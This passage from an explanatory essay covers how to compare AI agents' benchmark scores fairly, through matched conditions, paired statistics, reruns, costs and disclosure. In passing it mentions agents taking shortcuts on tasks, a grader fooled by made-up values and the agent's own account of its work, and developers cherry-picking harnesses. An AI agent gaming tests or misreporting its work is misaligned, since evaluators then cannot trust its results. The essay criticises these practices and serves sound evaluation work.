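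The differences in instructions and memory are harder to deal with. Laboratory B has to run its model again under Laboratory A's conditions, because no log can show how Model B would have behaved without the threat, the summaries or the notes.

The claim being tested determines which differences between runs make a comparison invalid. A firm choosing between two finished products can let each handle a long history in its own way, because that handling is part of what it would buy. The notes should then come from the firm's own past work, and both agents should receive the same instructions. If Laboratory B only wants to show that saved notes help, it can't use Run A, which has a different model. It needs a second run of its own model with an empty memory.

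Two companies' "high" reasoning settings may also involve different amounts of thinking, which is a reason to report the tokens each model used. Companies sometimes put a new model behind an old name, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi want reports to give the date of the run as well as the model's name. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds the host, the exact version of the evaluator's code and a label on each log showing whether it belongs to debugging, development or the final test. Without those labels, an evaluator might later count a debugging run as a result.

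Preparation makes the shortcut check more reliable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that benchmark designers close loopholes, write clear rules into the task and agree on what agents may do. Otherwise, two evaluators could read the same transcript and disagree about whether it contains a shortcut.

### Is a 6-point lead real?

Suppose Laboratory B repeats its test with everything matched and scores 66, against 60 for A. Because both models attempted the same tasks, their results can go in one table:

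| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| A fails | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

On 78 tasks the models had the same result, so those tasks don't favour either model. On the other 22, B won 14 and A won 8. If the models were equally good, each of the 22 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

p = 2 × P(14 or more heads in 22 tosses) ≈ 0.29

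This calculation is the *exact McNemar test*. Two equally good models would produce a gap of 6 points or more in about 29% of such comparisons, so the lead could easily be chance. That doesn't show that the models are equal. The standard error of the gap is

√(14 + 8 − (14 − 8)² ÷ 100) ÷ 100 ≈ 4.7 points

and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 15 points, which leaves room for a large advantage for B.

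A reader who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of tasks, which would give an interval from −7 to 19. Pairing the results by task makes the interval about a third narrower, because a hard task is hard for both models and its difficulty cancels out in the comparison.

The evidence can also be much stronger than the totals suggest. If B had passed all 60 tasks that A passed and 6 more, the scores would still be 60 and 66, but p would be 0.03. Readers need the result of each task to tell these cases apart, so a report should publish those results even if the tasks must stay secret.

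An evaluator would need about 480 tasks to detect a true gap of 6 points between two models four times out of five, if the models disagree on 22% of tasks. Many agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks.

### More reruns or more tasks

The evaluator could also run each model several times to reduce the effect of chance in individual attempts. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider range of questions like them. Reruns are less helpful for estimating generalized accuracy, because that estimate also depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers happened to pick.

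Suppose 13% of the 100 repairs flip when either model runs again. The part of the standard error that comes from rerun noise is then

√(0.13 ÷ (number of tasks × runs per model))

or 3.6 points with one run each and 1.6 with five. In the table above, the models' results differ from task to task with a variance of about 0.22. Rerun noise accounts for 0.13 of that. The other 0.09 comes from tasks that really do suit one model better, and reruns don't reduce it. If the gap stayed at 6 points, the 95% intervals would be roughly:

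| Test | Gap on these tasks | Gap on all tasks like them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run per model | −1 to 13 | −3 to 15 |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs per model | 3 to 9 | −1 to 13 |
| 500 tasks, 1 run per model | 3 to 9 | 2 to 10 |

With five runs, B would clearly be better at these 100 repairs but not clearly better at repairs in general. The last two rows each take 1,000 attempts, but the larger set of tasks gives an equally narrow interval for the tasks tested and a narrower one for repairs in general. An evaluator with money for more attempts should therefore add good tasks first, and rerun tasks only when there are no more to add. NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is, which can narrow the intervals further but requires extra assumptions.

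Some reruns are worth having in any case, because an average doesn't show how consistent an agent is. One agent might always repair the same 60 of 100 programs, while another has a 60% chance of repairing any program. Both average 60%, but a firm can give the first agent only the kinds of programs it can repair and rely on the result. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to the draft guidance announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, asks NIST to treat reliability as a goal of testing in its own right. In NIST's statistical report, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about logical validity, but their answers to any one question were more consistent for the table problems.

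These intervals assume that tasks don't affect one another, so if an agent carries notes between tasks, evaluators need to repeat the whole task sequence instead.

To find out why two runs differ, the evaluator should change one condition at a time. Laboratory B could run its model with and without the 40 notes, alternating between the two on the same days so that a slow server affects both equally. To learn whether the threat changes the effect of the notes, it would need to run all four combinations of notes and threat. Zhang, Xu and colleagues likewise recommend separating the effects of models and harnesses by running at least two models in each of at least two harnesses, while keeping the tasks, machine and stopping rules the same.

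### Cost, secrecy and selective honesty

Writing the record costs almost nothing once a harness saves it automatically, so the main expense is the extra runs. At AISI's cost of about $10 per attempt, 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000. Ordinary coding tasks can cost much less. Zhang, Xu and colleagues spent $215.79 on their grid of three models and three harnesses. An evaluator who can't afford enough runs can still publish the result with a wide interval or make a narrower claim.

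Secrecy is sometimes justified. OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose the claim, tasks, system, budget, elicitation methods and validity checks, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Nobody should publish AISI's attack harness, for example, and private tasks are harder for developers to train on. But a developer could also use the exception to withhold anything embarrassing, and *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026) points out that outsiders find it harder to scrutinise an evaluation when its methods, code and data are private.

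Evaluators can keep a detail secret and still let others check something about it. If two laboratories publish cryptographic hashes of their instructions, a reader can confirm that the texts are identical without seeing them. If the hashes differ, the reader can't tell whether the texts differ by a comma or by a threat, but a trusted outsider can read both. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to private reasoning on a similar basis since GPT-5. At a minimum, evaluators can mark a field as withheld and explain why, so that readers don't assume a run had no system prompt when the prompt was kept secret.

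Complete disclosure doesn't make runs under different conditions comparable. The table for Laboratories A and B is complete, and it shows that their published scores can't be used to rank the models. Full disclosure can even make a misleading result look credible. A developer could try 20 harnesses, choose the one in which its own model does best and its rival does worst, and publish a complete and accurate card for it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this. Preregistering the choice of harnesses would make it harder to do.

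Even a full record of a run doesn't make its score reliable if the grader is bad. In an audit of nine benchmarks, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that the original grader of one, ComtradeBench, checked the format of an answer and the agent's own account of its work, but never the values. Made-up values in the right format could score as well as correct ones. Any report could also state a conclusion that its scores don't support, as the researchers did for three of the benchmarks. One such conclusion is that a ranking of models under one harness holds for the models in general.

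### A minimum for small evaluators

The Network leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should put first. For a comparison of two models or two conditions, a reasonable minimum would be:

1. Before the test, write down the claim and the one difference it concerns.
2. Have the harness save the record, including the exact instructions, the contents of memory at the start, and every limit.
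3. Run both sides on the same tasks, with the same rule for crashes and shortcuts.
4. Run one side a second time to see how many tasks flip with nothing changed.
5. Read the transcripts of the tasks on which the two sides differ, then a sample of the tasks that both passed.
6. Publish the result of each task and an interval for the gap.

With 100 tasks, this takes 300 attempts, or about $3,000 at $10 each. Twenty-two disagreements mean reading 44 transcripts instead of 200, and those are the tasks that produce the gap. The reading also includes a sample of tasks that both sides passed, because one side could have used a shortcut that hides another disagreement.

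A firm with only 30 tasks of its own can follow the same steps, but it will detect only large differences. At the same rate of disagreement, the two models would differ on about 7 of the 30 tasks. One model would have to win all 7 for the gap to be statistically significant, because a 6-to-1 split has a p-value of 0.125.
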